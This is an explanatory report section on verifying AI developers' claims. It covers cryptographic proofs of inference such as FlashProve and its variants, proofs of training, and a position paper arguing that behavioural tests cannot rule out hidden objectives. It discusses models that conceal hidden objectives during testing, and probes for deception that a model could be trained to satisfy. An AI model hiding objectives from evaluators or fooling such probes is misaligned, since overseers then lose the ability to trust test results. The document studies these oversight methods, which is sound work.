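Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements. One high-end GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds. The provider also needs 39 minutes to prepare the model, and one preparation covers about 16 million requests.

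Proving a text with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process it. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, while FlashProve could do it in about nine seconds. A provider could prove only a random 1% of its replies, as long as it couldn't tell in advance which ones. Proving would then take less GPU time than processing the prompts.

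Spot checks of that kind wouldn't yet work on an ordinary AI service, because FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and add some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's choices, and none matched at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to prove its replies.

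FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, roughly 770 words, while many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to several million tokens. FlashProve works only for models that, like Maverick, use only part of their network for each token. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time a proof takes might leak some information about the weights.

The software could contain mistakes too. Anthropic's team proved the protocol secure in Lean, a proof assistant, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, though it agreed with the slower, verified one on every test proof.

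FlashProve would be most useful to an overseer for checking that the model on sale is the one that was safety-tested. An outside tester could collect proofs during its tests, and customers could later check the replies they receive against the same fingerprint. A company could also prove which model had carried out a security analysis. But no customer would have received a proof from the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never sold it. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy the system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

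### Cheaper proofs and looser guarantees

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, aims to avoid the mismatch with ordinary services. The model runs as usual, and the provider then proves that a random sample of its calculations was correct to within normal rounding error. The formula for the chance of catching a cheat is the same as for back-checks, with the share of incorrect calculations replacing the share of omitted cases.

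Song needs far more checks than an inspector would, because a provider can generate proofs in private and discard the failures. If half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 checks all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would still have less than one chance in a trillion of succeeding. The system uses three such sets of checks, or 315 in all.

At this default setting, a provider could skip nearly half the work in every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as using a cheaper model, makes nearly all the work wrong and so gets caught. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving. With a lighter set of 153 checks, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

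Other researchers give up some secrecy or certainty. *Sable* (2026) proves the exact calculation of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits an auditor who is allowed to see them. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues have the provider store the steps of a calculation in a Merkle tree and open randomly chosen parts. In a test on a model with seven billion parameters, this avoided the minutes a full proof would take, but the sample could miss a small deviation.

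If a government institute can hold a copy of the weights, it may not need any of these proofs. It could rerun a random sample of requests and compare the answers with the originals, if the developer also supplies the full inputs and the random numbers the model used.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, changes the model's hash even if the behaviour hardly changes, so an overseer can see that the deployed model differs from the tested one but not how. A proof of training could show that the new weights came from a declared procedure. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a prototype that takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof, which an auditor can check in under half a second. Its benchmarks used synthetic inputs, so they don't show the time and computing power needed to prove a developer's real training run.

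| Method | Model tested | Measured cost | The overseer has to trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained log | Any | Negligible | That entries were true and complete when logged | In use |
| Attested audit | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the price of a GPU | The chip's maker | Prototype |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, compressed | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | The cryptography and the checking software | Prototype |
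| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds of GPU time per proof | The same, plus the limits set for rounding error | Prototype |

### Can tests show that a model has no hidden objectives?

All these methods can prove that a developer ran a certain test on a certain model and got a certain score. In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue from four premises that for some dangers even an honestly reported score proves little.

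1. Laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, for example, or that its most dangerous abilities stay within limits.
2. Assessors mostly gather this evidence by observing what models do in tests.
3. A model that conceals a hidden objective during tests produces the same results as a model without one.
4. Evidence from inside the model could reveal the difference, but outside assessors rarely have the access they need, and the methods are immature.

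They conclude that behavioural tests, however well run, can't support such claims. They accept that the tests work well for other purposes, such as showing that a model has a certain ability or measuring its bias.

The first premise is open to doubt. Seth and Sankarapu list 21 laws and frameworks but checked only four of them against the original text. They also acknowledge that a company may be able to comply by supplying documents or vouching for itself, so the word "demands" in their title is rather strong.

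The best reply to the third premise is that an overseer doesn't need certainty. If a set of tests would expose half of all models with hidden objectives, a clean result lowers a 20% suspicion to 11%. Only perfect concealment would leave it at 20%. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices routinely rely on probabilities like these. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, while nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI. This seems right, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that clean tests are evidence whose strength nobody can yet measure.

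Researchers can begin to find out by planting hidden objectives in models and seeing who discovers them. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such exercise, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better than a team without access to the model's data. Because the teams differed in more than their tools, the exercise doesn't show how much the tools helped.

They also cite a study of linear probes, simple statistical tests that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If deception is rare, even that error rate could make most alarms false. For example, if 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten alarms would be real.

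Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which an outsider reproduces three kinds of internal evidence inside a protected environment and publishes the result, whether good or bad. The outsider would run a probe, disable parts of the model to see which ones its safe behaviour depends on, and compare the model before and after safety training. They think parts of this are feasible for models of seven to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

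The objection they consider strongest is that internal evidence could be just as fragile as tests. A probe can give consistent results while tracking the wrong thing, and a developer could train a model to satisfy it. They reply that three kinds of evidence are harder to fool than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers to prove less. The first part of that reply holds only if the three kinds don't share the same weakness, which is hard to know in advance.

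In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the two highest of their AI Assurance Levels were not yet feasible. FlashProve has since made one kind of check much faster, but no method in this section deals with every way a report can mislead.

| Failure | Methods that help | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded events | Serial numbers for every run; monitoring devices outside the developer's control | Anything that also bypasses the numbering or the devices |
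| Altered records | A chained log, if the overseer holds the latest hash | Whether entries were true when logged |
| Selected data | A commitment to the full list in advance; random draws from a Merkle tree | Whether the list was complete |
| Tested model differs from the deployed one | Attested audits; FlashProve | How models that the developer uses only internally behave |
| Misleading summaries | Hashes that tie quotations to the original records; proof of which AI model wrote a summary | Whether the summary is fair |
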